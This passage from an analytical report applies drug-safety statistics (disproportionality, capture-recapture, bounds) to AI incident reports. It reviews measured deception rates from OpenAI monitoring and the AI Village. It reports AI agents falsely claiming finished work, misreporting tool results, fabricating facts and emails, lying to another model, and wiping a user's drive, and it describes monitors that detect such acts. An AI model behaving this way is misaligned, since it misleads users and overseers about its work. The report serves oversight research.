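They also gave every month in each series one of six labels, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", using the same rules for both. The labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Kappa, the agreement measure described earlier, has an unweighted form that counts only exact matches:

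**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

This is close to zero, but the test was somewhat harsh. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months could not match because their label never applied to the state's series. In the other 39, the labels agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The two records also don't cover quite the same events, because the database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, anyone relying on the news-based count would have learned very little about when collisions were rising or falling.

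Abraham and colleagues then divided incidents by miles for December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data. The raw count was nearly flat. Incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, with a p-value of 0.274. If the true trend were flat, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. They conclude that growing deployment, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that, but also with no change in the rate. The incident counts also still came from news reports, which had already failed to track collisions, and accurate mileage doesn't correct those counts.

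Reading the reports worked better than counting them. The researchers used the database alone to pick out Waymo's first incident in California, the arrival of its competitor Cruise, and Cruise's later departure, all of which changed how much driving took place. But they already knew the industry's history, so this wasn't a blind test.

The Observatory shouldn't have the AI Incident Database's trouble with empty months, because it found about 140 incidents a month in its first five months. But deception is otherwise harder to track than collisions, because a false claim is much harder to notice and there is no mandatory record of AI deceptions to check the Observatory against.

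### When use grows faster than the news

A ratio of incidents to use can fall even if AI systems go wrong as often as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of use. The incident index combines lawsuits, incidents from news reports, and the safety actions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, business spending and tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by just over 80% in total.

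Trout and colleagues think this suggests that AI is becoming more reliable per use, though they call the result directional and not definitive. When they removed one series at a time, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, so the fall didn't depend on any single series.

The size of the fall depends heavily on which reports are counted and which measure of use they are divided by. Incidents in the AI Incident Database per dollar of business spending on AI models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level in one year. Each measure of use has its own distortion. User numbers miss how heavily each person uses AI, and reasoning models inflate token counts because they can use vastly more tokens for a slightly better answer.

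A more basic problem is that news coverage has limits. Business spending on AI models grew 25-fold in those two years, and it is hard to imagine journalists writing 25 times as many stories about AI failures, or the database's editors processing them. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI becomes routine. If so, the ratio fell partly because a smaller share of failures made the news.

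### A worked estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both the harm and the exposure for one narrow problem. The exposure was the number of conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm was the number of those in which the chatbot encouraged either one or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
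|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

Someone who looked only at the harmful responses would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. Per conversation, they had become safer.

No public source counts these conversations, so the researchers estimated their number from partial data. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, took the roughly 18% who are in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up the figure to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The most important remaining assumptions came from OpenAI.

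| Figure based on OpenAI's data | Value | How the estimate uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | For every chatbot, throughout both years |
| Undesired responses, January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% | For every chatbot |
| Undesired responses, August and September 2025 | 20% | For every chatbot |
| Undesired responses, October to December 2025 | 8% | For every chatbot |

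The rate depends almost entirely on one of these assumptions, the percentages of undesired responses. If the true share of users were 0.3% instead of 0.15% in both years, the numbers of conversations and harmful responses would both double, and the rate would stay the same. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% that the researchers assumed for every month of that year. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of the three percentages, weighted by the number of conversations in each period.

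The fall is therefore mostly OpenAI's account of its own improvement, applied to the whole industry. OpenAI measured the responses on "challenging" conversations, so the true rates for ordinary ones may well be lower. Its competitors may also have improved less. If they handled 35% of the conversations and 60% of their responses stayed harmful throughout, the rate for 2025 would be a little over 0.4, a smaller improvement.

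Mengesha and colleagues assumed the harm estimates could be off by up to a factor of two and the exposure estimates by up to a factor of 1.5. Both margins were rough judgments. In a simulation with those margins, harm per conversation fell while exposure grew in 58.6% of runs and rose in 9.8%. In the remaining 31.6%, the trend was too weak to classify.

Their search of the AI Incident Database shows what happens without this work. They found two cases of the harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that each summarized many cases. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the count rose partly because OpenAI published that figure.

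### How much more use would explain the 4.9-fold rise?

The same reasoning applies to the Observatory's finding that incidents rose 4.9-fold between its first and last 32-day periods. Leaving out false reports, the growth has three parts:

**Growth in incidents = growth in use × growth in the true rate × growth in reporting**

Reporting grows when people become more likely to notice a deception or post about it, or when their posts become more likely to be collected. If those chances did not change, use would have to grow 4.9-fold, as much as the reports did, for the true rate of deception to stay flat. If people became 1.7 times as willing to report, use would need to grow only about 2.9-fold (4.9 ÷ 1.7). The 1.7 is a guess. It happens to equal the growth in posts that passed the Observatory's pre-screening, but those posts would also increase if people used AI more.

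Published figures on use between October 2025 and March 2026 fall on both sides of these thresholds. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports traces of coding agents in 15% to 19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found them in 22.20% to 28.66% of a sample of 128,018 projects by 21 February 2026, about 1.5 times the October share. Codex use grew much faster. Kahn reported in early March that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users, more than triple the earlier figure, and that its weekly token volume had grown fivefold.

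The table shows what each figure would imply about the true rate of deception. It also includes Trout and colleagues' usage index, which grew by an average of 350% a year. That is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 1.65 in four months, roughly the gap between the Observatory's two periods.

| Measure of use | Growth in use | Implied change in true rate if reporting was constant | Implied change if reporting rose 1.7 times |
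|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub projects with traces of agents | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| General AI use at its 2023–2025 pace | 1.65 times | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Codex weekly users | 3 times | 1.6 times | 0.96 times |
| Codex tokens per week | 5 times | 0.98 times | 0.58 times |

Depending on the row and column, deception per use either more than tripled or fell by about 40%.

The GitHub figure probably understates the growth in agent use. It counts projects that show traces of an agent, so a project that went from one agent commit to thousands adds nothing to the growth. The census by Khosravani and Mockus doesn't correct for this. Its total for Claude Code rose by only 4% between its October and April snapshots, and both snapshots list 17,295 projects, which suggests that the later total was not a full recount.

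The Codex figures have the opposite weakness, because they describe one fast-growing product that may have taken users from others. It is also uncertain when the tripling began. Kahn links it to a model released in February, while LatestLY (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated it from the start of the year. Altman's date fits better with OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which put weekly users at over 5 million in June, more than six times the number when the desktop app came out in February. That implies about 800,000 users in early February, so growth to 1.6 million would be a doubling rather than a tripling. Either way, the figures leave out any growth between October and December, which would lower the implied rate of deception further.

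Tokens grew faster than users, so Codex processed about 1.7 times as much text per user. Whether that counts as more exposure to deception depends on what the reports are divided by. Longer jobs give an agent more chances to deceive, but a reasoning model can also use more tokens on the same job.

Some of the exposure was new. OpenClaw, a popular framework for building agents that can control a user's email and other accounts, came out in November 2025, so it had no October use from which to calculate growth. Comparing each product with itself over time would avoid this problem. The Observatory already records which product each incident involves. Dividing Codex incidents by Codex tasks in October and again in March would be far more informative than any row in the table.

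Growth in use is a weaker explanation for July 2026, when the Observatory's monthly count nearly doubled. Codex's weekly users grew by an average of about 46% a month between early March and early June. Even at that pace, use would take nearly two months to double.

Over a longer period, though, use grew faster than incidents. The Observatory recorded about ten incidents a day in July, about the same as in February and early March, while the number of Codex users had more than tripled by June. If Codex is a fair guide to the use of agents, incidents per user had fallen by about two-thirds by July, which newspapers called a record month. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents had become more honest. Users may have tired of posting about incidents. The mix of users had also changed, and by June about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers. Knowledge workers were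 growing in number more than three times as fast as developers, and they may be less inclined to post an agent's mistakes on X.

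## What can statistics recover from biased reports?

Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a medicine, so they use statistics that don't require that number. The most common method is disproportionality analysis, in which researchers check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. They divide one count of reports by another, so they don't need to know the number of users, messages or tasks.

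### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose a collection contains 1,200 complaints about AI models, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Deception reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| Other models | c = 60 | d = 940 | 1,000 |

Deception makes up 20% of the reports about Model A and 6% of the reports about other models. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares.

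**PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 0.20 ÷ 0.06 = 3.3**

**ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (40 × 940) ÷ (160 × 60) = 3.9**

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* describes a common rule under which a combination deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chance alone would rarely produce a chi-square that large. Model A easily passes, with a chi-square of about 41.

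A model's popularity doesn't affect these ratios. If Model A had ten times as many users and ten times as many reports of every kind, deception would still make up 20% of its reports. A general trend toward reporting deception also cancels out of the ROR, provided it affects every model equally.

The effect of a viral story about Model A does not cancel out. If the story prompts 60 more people to report deceptions by Model A, the model will have 100 deception reports out of 260. The PRR rises to 6.4 and the ROR to 9.8, although the model's behavior has not changed.

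Confidence intervals do not reveal this. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) points out that they account for random variation but not for systematic bias. The 95% interval for the PRR runs from 2.3 to 4.8 before the story and from 4.8 to 8.6 after it, which looks like strong evidence of a real change.

### Why the ratio doesn't compare risks

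A high PRR doesn't mean that a model deceives more often. Suppose the developer fixes half of Model A's ordinary faults, and reports of problems other than deception fall from 160 to 80. Deception now makes up a third of Model A's reports, so its PRR rises from 3.3 to 5.6 even though the model deceives no more often than before.

The reason becomes clear if each number in the table is written as exposure, multiplied by the true rate of the problem, multiplied by the chance that a case gets recognized, reported and captured. Exposure cancels, which leaves:

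**ROR = (relative rate of deception ÷ relative rate of other faults) × relative reporting bias**

Both relative rates compare Model A with the other models. The last term measures how much more likely Model A's deceptions are to reach the collection than its other faults, compared with the same ratio for the other models. The ROR equals the relative rate of deception only if Model A has other faults exactly as often as the other models and the last term is 1, or if departures from these two conditions cancel out. Reports alone can't establish either condition.

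The reason people use a product can also distort the ratio. In the World Health Organization's database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports linking insulin to ischemic stroke, compared with an expected 114. The expected number is how many such reports there would be if strokes made up the same share of insulin reports as of the whole database. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 were of stroke, compared with an expected 166.

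The equivalent for AI is the type of work, so analysts should compare reports about a coding agent with other reports about coding.

Restricting the data to serious reports can also hide a real pattern. Doctors know that the cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and the full database has 359 reports of heart failure with it, compared with an expected 152. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only serious reports, they found 261, fewer than the expected 291. The expected count rose because pembrolizumab patients are so ill that many of their reports about other problems also count as serious. A collection of AI incident reports that accepts only severe cases could lose a real pattern in the same way.

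Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that disproportionality does not measure relative risk, even after adjustments like these. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* mentions a few studies that found a weak correlation between the two for known side effects, but also warns against "pharmacovigilance syndrome", the habit of using side-effect reports to infer causes, estimate frequency or rank drugs by safety. Ranking AI models by PRR would be the same mistake.

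The Loss of Control Observatory's published incidents can't support even a basic version of this analysis, because they include no ordinary complaints for the "other reports" column. The Observatory's researchers have already collected posts about ordinary errors, and could use them to fill much of that column.

### When one product hides another

Many reports about one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect researchers call masking. Statins are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, or muscle breakdown, and account for 43% of the reports of it in the WHO database. That raises the number of such reports that analysts expect for every other drug. The antidepressant venlafaxine didn't stand out until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports that linked statins to rhabdomyolysis, it stood out as early as 2003, with 14 reports when six were expected.

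The effect varies between reactions. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010), in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, calculated how many cases a hypothetical new drug would need among its first 50 reports to trigger an alert. For bleeding, the number fell from nine to four once they removed drugs already known to cause it, and for stroke it fell from five to three. For the other five reactions they studied, the number changed little or not at all.

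The invented collection has the same problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reports about other models concern Model B, and 12 of those 100 are about deception.

| Model B compared with | Deception share for B | Deception share for the comparison group | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other models, before the viral story about A | 12% | 8.0% | 1.50 |
| All other models, after the story | 12% | 12.8% | 0.94 |
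| All other models except A | 12% | 5.3% | 2.25 |

Model B passes the usual threshold of 2 only if the analyst leaves out Model A. After the viral story, Model B looks slightly more honest than average, though its own reports have not changed.

### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture can be used to estimate how many events are missing from a collection, which disproportionality analysis does not do. Ecologists, who largely developed the method, catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

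Two incomplete lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches. Chapman's formula, which includes a correction for small numbers, estimates the total, T, from the length of each list (n₁ and n₂) and the number of incidents on both (m):

**T = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 60, and 20 appear on both. The estimated total number of incidents is 101 × 61 ÷ 21 − 1, or about 292. The lists contain 140 different incidents between them, so about 152 are missing from both. The 95% interval for this total runs from 204 to 381.

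This method has worked in drug safety. A rotavirus vaccine sold in the United States in 1998 and 1999 caused intussusception, a blockage of the bowel, in some infants. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) combined reports to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting scheme, with cases from two studies of the vaccine, all from the same 19 states and seven months. The researchers matched VAERS reports to study cases by birth date, sex, state, date of vaccination and date of diagnosis, and found 35 matches among 84 cases. They estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of all cases.

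They also estimated that the risk of intussusception was 22.7 times as high as normal three to seven days after vaccination, and 4.4 times as high after eight to 14 days. Both figures were similar to those in the two original studies, but this is only partial confirmation because the analysis reused cases from those studies. The conditions were unusually good because a blocked bowel is hard to miss, the records contained precise dates, and two of the three sources didn't depend on anybody deciding to file a report.

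### Would this work for AI incidents?

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that applied capture-recapture to hospital records and side-effect reports, gives six conditions for using the method. The lists of cases must contain only real cases under the same definition, cover the same time and place, and describe a closed population, which nobody joins or leaves. Every case must have an equal chance of capture, researchers must find all the matches between lists, and the lists must be independent. The AI collections break several of these conditions.

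Incident databases can define incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database, which had 657 incidents in May 2024, with AIAAIC, a similar collection that had 905. The AI Incident Database requires harm or near harm, while AIAAIC also accepts controversies. A controversy that involved neither harm nor near harm can therefore appear only in AIAAIC. Capture-recapture would treat its absence from the AI Incident Database as evidence of poor coverage and overestimate the total.

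Matching is also difficult. For their estimate on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's monitor, which returned 77 entries for 2025. Once they removed duplicates and articles that summarized many cases, only three individual cases remained.

The lack of independence between sources is probably the biggest problem for AI. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on the news, and journalists also use material from incident collections. According to the AI Incident Database, The Guardian relied on its analysis for a story about deepfake fraud, and the OECD's monitor has an entry based on press coverage of the Observatory. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes cases that one source passes to another as "precaptured" and shows that they can seriously bias the estimate.

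In the example with two lists, suppose the editors of the second list add 20 incidents copied from the first. The second list now has 80 incidents, 40 of them shared, and the estimated total falls from 292 to about 199. The true number of incidents has not changed, but the lists now look far more complete. Viral posts also lower the estimate, even if nobody copies anything, because every collector sees them. The agent that wiped a user's D: drive and the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer both appear in the Observatory's data and in the AI Incident Database.

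The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which should make it less dependent on the press. But lists from very different sources may share very few incidents, which makes the estimate unstable, as *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* explains. If the lists of 100 and 60 shared only two incidents, the estimated total would be about 2,053. One more shared incident would reduce it to about 1,539, and one fewer would raise it to about 3,080.

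An experiment with AI agents shows how badly lists that fail together can mislead. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while cutting off the software that delivered two kinds of activity log. The same outage affected both logs. Each run contained between 316 and 353 actions, and estimates from the two logs alone were too low by an average of 54. Their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left their environment, the intervals contained the true number in 269 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems.)

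This kind of failure may not be visible in the result. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common among actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before.

### Events with no chance of being reported

Unequal chances of capture also bias the estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If the same well-known incidents tend to appear on every list, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

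The extreme case is an incident that has no chance of appearing on any list. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptions. Users notice 200 of them, and two independent lists each capture 100 of those 200, with 50 appearing on both. Chapman's formula gives a total of 199, with an interval from 172 to 226. This is very close to the number of deceptions that users noticed, but it leaves out the other 800.

Applied to user reports, capture-recapture can at best estimate how many deceptions users noticed but didn't report. More lists of user reports wouldn't change this, because users who believe a false claim don't report it to anyone. Including unnoticed deceptions would require at least one list from people who checked the agents' work whether or not a user had complained.

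### Bounds instead of estimates

If nobody knows how many cases are missing, an analyst can report the range of values compatible with the data and a stated assumption. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend it for research that uses the AI Incident Database, because the database overrepresents highly visible events. They note that the range widens as the share of unreported cases grows.

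Suppose that 60% of reported deceptions are false claims of finished work, and an analyst wants to know the share among all deceptions. If u is the unreported share, the lowest possible answer assumes that none of the unreported cases are of this kind, and the highest assumes that all of them are:

**0.6 × (1 − u) ≤ true share ≤ 0.6 × (1 − u) + u**

| Share of deceptions unreported (u) | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
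|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 48% | 68% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 94% | 4% | 98% |

The last row uses the median level of underreporting for drug reactions. At that level, the reports provide almost no information about how common each kind of deception is.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. In the first invented example, the ROR for Model A was 3.9. If an analyst can justify assuming that reporting bias at most doubled or halved this ratio, the unbiased ratio lies between 2.0 and 7.8. Bias alone then can't explain the excess, because it would have to inflate the ratio at least 3.9-fold. But the unbiased ratio still compares deception with other faults, so Model A might deceive no more often than its rivals.

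Capture-recapture can also give a range. Without Chapman's small correction, the lists of 100 and 60 give a total of 300 if they are independent. If being on one list could as much as double an incident's odds of being on the other, the total could be from 300 to 460. In both cases, the limit is difficult to justify. Drug researchers can base theirs on dozens of studies of underreporting, but nobody has measured how many AI deceptions go unreported.

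### When a trend can be trusted

Estimating a trend takes less information than estimating a total. If a collection captures 6% of incidents every year, its count will double when the number of incidents doubles, even if nobody knows the capture rate. Mengesha and colleagues argue on this basis that stable biases cancel out between two periods, provided that the measurement method stays the same. But if the capture rate rises from 6% to 9%, the count grows by half even if the number of incidents doesn't change.

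Bounds can help here too. The Observatory's count rose 4.9-fold between its first and last 32-day periods. If we ignore false reports and assume that an incident's chance of reaching the collection at most doubled or halved, the number of real incidents rose between 2.5-fold and 9.8-fold. If that chance could have risen fivefold, the data are compatible with no increase. These bounds apply to the number of incidents, not the rate per use, because people also used AI more.

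Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts the AI Incident Database's figures, warns that the counts for past years keep changing. Recent years can therefore look too low until editors catch up. It would be fairer to compare each year's count as it stood, say, three months after the year ended.

Counting rules also change. After its number of incidents more than doubled in a year, the AI Incident Database announced plans for a new category, the "variant", to cope with the growth. If editors file some events as variants instead of incidents, the incident count will grow more slowly even if AI systems behave no differently. Analysts could avoid this false trend by applying the new rule to the old entries.

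### What reports can establish without a rate

A few good reports can establish that something happens, even when the statistics show nothing unusual. The WHO database has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight in people taking the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the expected 37. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre nevertheless identified a possible side effect in 2009 from just 16 cases, as Fusaroli and colleagues recount. The cases came from eight countries, and montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of the 16. In four cases, the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again. For AI, the equivalent would be a handful of complete transcripts from unrelated users, showing a behavior that recurs when someone repeats the task.

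Reports can also reveal kinds of behavior that nobody thought to test for, a use that Wei and Heim list. One example is the Observatory's case of Claude Code lying to Gemini to get a video transcribed. A single case can't show how often models deceive each other, but it gives researchers a reason to investigate.

A collection of reports also gives a lower bound on the true number of events, provided the entries are real, distinct and of the right kind. Only 182 of the Observatory's 698 incidents scored 6 or higher, and some involved no deception, so a cautious lower bound for deception would be well below 698.

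Finally, reports can provide a hypothesis to test. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, began their investigation in May 1999 after VAERS had received nine reports of intussusception, a bowel blockage. Nine reports couldn't show whether the vaccine raised the risk, or by how much, so the researchers studied infants in 19 states. The vaccine later came off the market, and *Risk of Intussusception After Rotavirus Vaccination* (2017) puts the increase in risk at 37-fold.

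Nine posts about an agent that falsely claims to have saved files could likewise give its developer a pattern to search for in the logs, such as tasks in which the agent said it had saved a file but never wrote one to disk.

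## What rates have been found by examining whole sets of AI records?

A developer that searches its own logs can find deception without waiting for a user to notice it. If it examines every conversation from some period, or a random sample of them, it also knows how many it examined, which is the denominator that user reports lack. OpenAI has published several such rates, as has the AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and open-ended goals and lets the public watch.

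### ChatGPT conversations

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the reasoning that its models wrote before answering, using a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, a reasoning model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of its successor, GPT-5 thinking.

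Most factual errors fall outside this definition, because a model can be wrong without misrepresenting anything about itself. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's contained at least one major factual error. Counting all of these responses as deceptive would give o3 a rate more than four times as high as the monitor's.

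OpenAI also measured deception in tasks that it had made partly or wholly impossible, and the rates were much higher. GPT-5 thinking responded deceptively in 17% of the coding tasks and o3 in 47%. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 9% for GPT-5 thinking and 87% for o3. In all of these tasks the model has a failure it could hide, which isn't true of most ordinary requests. If GPT-5 thinking deceived in 17% of such situations in normal use and never in any other, the situations would need to account for only about one in eight responses to produce the overall rate of 2.1%.

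Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI broke deception down by type in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and January 2026. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the last response in each conversation for each type of behavior.

| Behavior | Per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.2 | Per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 |
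|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when the reasoning indicates it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
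| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

One response can belong to several rows, so adding the rows may count some responses more than once. The sum gives the highest possible overall rate, and the largest row gives the lowest. The graders found at least one of these problems in between 0.32% and 1.11% of GPT-5.4's responses and between 0.27% and 0.91% of GPT-5.2's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also treats needless requests for confirmation as deceptive, but including them would raise GPT-5.4's upper limit only to 1.13%.

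These ranges are lower than the 2.1% for GPT-5 thinking, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's models became more honest. The later study used different graders and categories, and the two sets of conversations may have differed too. Comparisons within the later study are safer. The models in it differed most in how often they misreported their tools. GPT-5.4 did this about three times as often as GPT-5.2, while the rate of false claims about finished work hardly changed.

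Even a comparison within one study depends on when the researchers took their samples. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

The rates also suggest that few deceptions reach the public collections. At GPT-5.4's rate, a million responses would include about 2,600 false claims of finished work. The Loss of Control Observatory found 698 incidents of every kind, across all AI products, in five months. Most of the 2,600 would probably be too minor for the Observatory to count, but its collection is still very unlikely to be close to complete.

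### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own employees use. IT Brief UK reported that this monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task) in five months. None of the real conversations triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rate was at most about one such alert per 20,000 trajectories.

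Milder deception was more common, but *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports only that it made up less than 1% of traffic.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through internal channels and found others that nobody had reported. This comparison is the nearest AI equivalent to the hospital studies that measured underreporting of drug reactions. With the number of cases in each group, one could calculate the share of flagged incidents that OpenAI's staff reported. That share would probably be higher than the public's, because people who build AI systems know what to look for and whom to tell.

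Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses simulations to estimate how it will behave. It takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last response, and has the new model write a replacement. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes using this method on the company's internal coding work, with a second model imitating the responses of any outside tools. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4 for severity. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. The grades cover deception along with other misaligned behavior, such as ignoring a user's limits on which code to change.

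Simulated rates are forecasts, and they can be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT with the rates observed after its release. They predicted 198 misreported tool results per 100,000 responses and found 207, a close match given that the previous model's rate was 65. But they predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts and found 322, and they predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator behavior and found 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and think better engineering could fix many of them.

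### The AI Village

The AI Village's records don't belong to an AI developer. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) describes a review of 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning. The review found 64 cases, about 0.06% of the summaries, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so, for instance by reporting fake web addresses or actions it hadn't taken.

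Casual observers had either missed these cases or looked before they happened. Tekofsky's earlier article, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, said that the project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without anyone noticing a clear example. The later article covers 19 models, so some of the 64 cases may be more recent. Still, people who had been watching these agents closely and writing about their dishonesty reported no clear case until they searched systematically.

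The earlier article also includes a far higher rate. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained false claims. Heifer International, a charity, had declined to use a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. One agent described the rejection to the others as validation, and the agents then told other organizations that Heifer had tested the tool or was using it. They also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

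Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie or exaggerate behind these emails. One agent's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation, with no sign that the agent had noticed the conflict.

The 300 emails are also much weaker evidence than 300 separate conversations would be, because one agent's misreading spread to the rest and each agent carried its memory from one email to the next. If Heifer had replied differently, a large share of the false claims might never have appeared.

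### Why the rates differ so much

| Source and system | Population and unit | What counted | Detector | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ChatGPT responses | Misrepresenting reasoning or actions | Automated monitor reading the model's reasoning | A "large set" | 4.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 thinking | ChatGPT responses | The same | The same | A "large set" | 2.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Last ChatGPT response in each conversation | Any of seven deceptive behaviors | GPT-5 Thinking as grader | About 200,000 | 0.27% to 0.91% |
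| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Last ChatGPT response in each conversation | Any of seven deceptive behaviors | GPT-5 Thinking as grader | About 700,000 | 0.32% to 1.11% |
| *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents*, coding agents | OpenAI's internal coding traffic | Deception of any severity | GPT-5.4 as monitor | Tens of millions of trajectories | Under 1% |
| IT Brief UK, the same agents | OpenAI's internal coding trajectories | Misaligned behavior of moderate severity | The same | Tens of millions | About 0.005% or less |
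| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Simulated final turns of internal coding work | Misaligned behavior at level 3 of 4 | Automated monitor | Unspecified | 0.01% |
| Tekofsky, 19 models | Summaries of AI Village agents' reasoning | Stated intent to fabricate, then doing so | Review of the summaries | 109,000 | 0.06% |
| Tekofsky, four Claude agents | Emails that the agents tried to send | Any false claim | Reading the emails | About 300 | Over 50% |

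The highest rate is about 10,000 times the lowest, yet all of them could be correct. Suppose someone examines 100,000 responses from one model. 5,000 contain a false statement, in 2,000 the model misrepresents what it did, in 300 its reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false, and 10 of those could have caused serious harm. The examiner could correctly report a rate of 5%, 2%, 0.3% or 0.01%, depending on what they count.

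The main difference between the two AI Village rates is that an email counted if it contained a false claim, while a reasoning summary counted only if it showed an intention to make one. Many of the emails would probably qualify as deceptive under the behavioral definition, because their false claims served the agents' goal of promoting their work, but there is no good evidence that any would qualify under a definition that requires intent.

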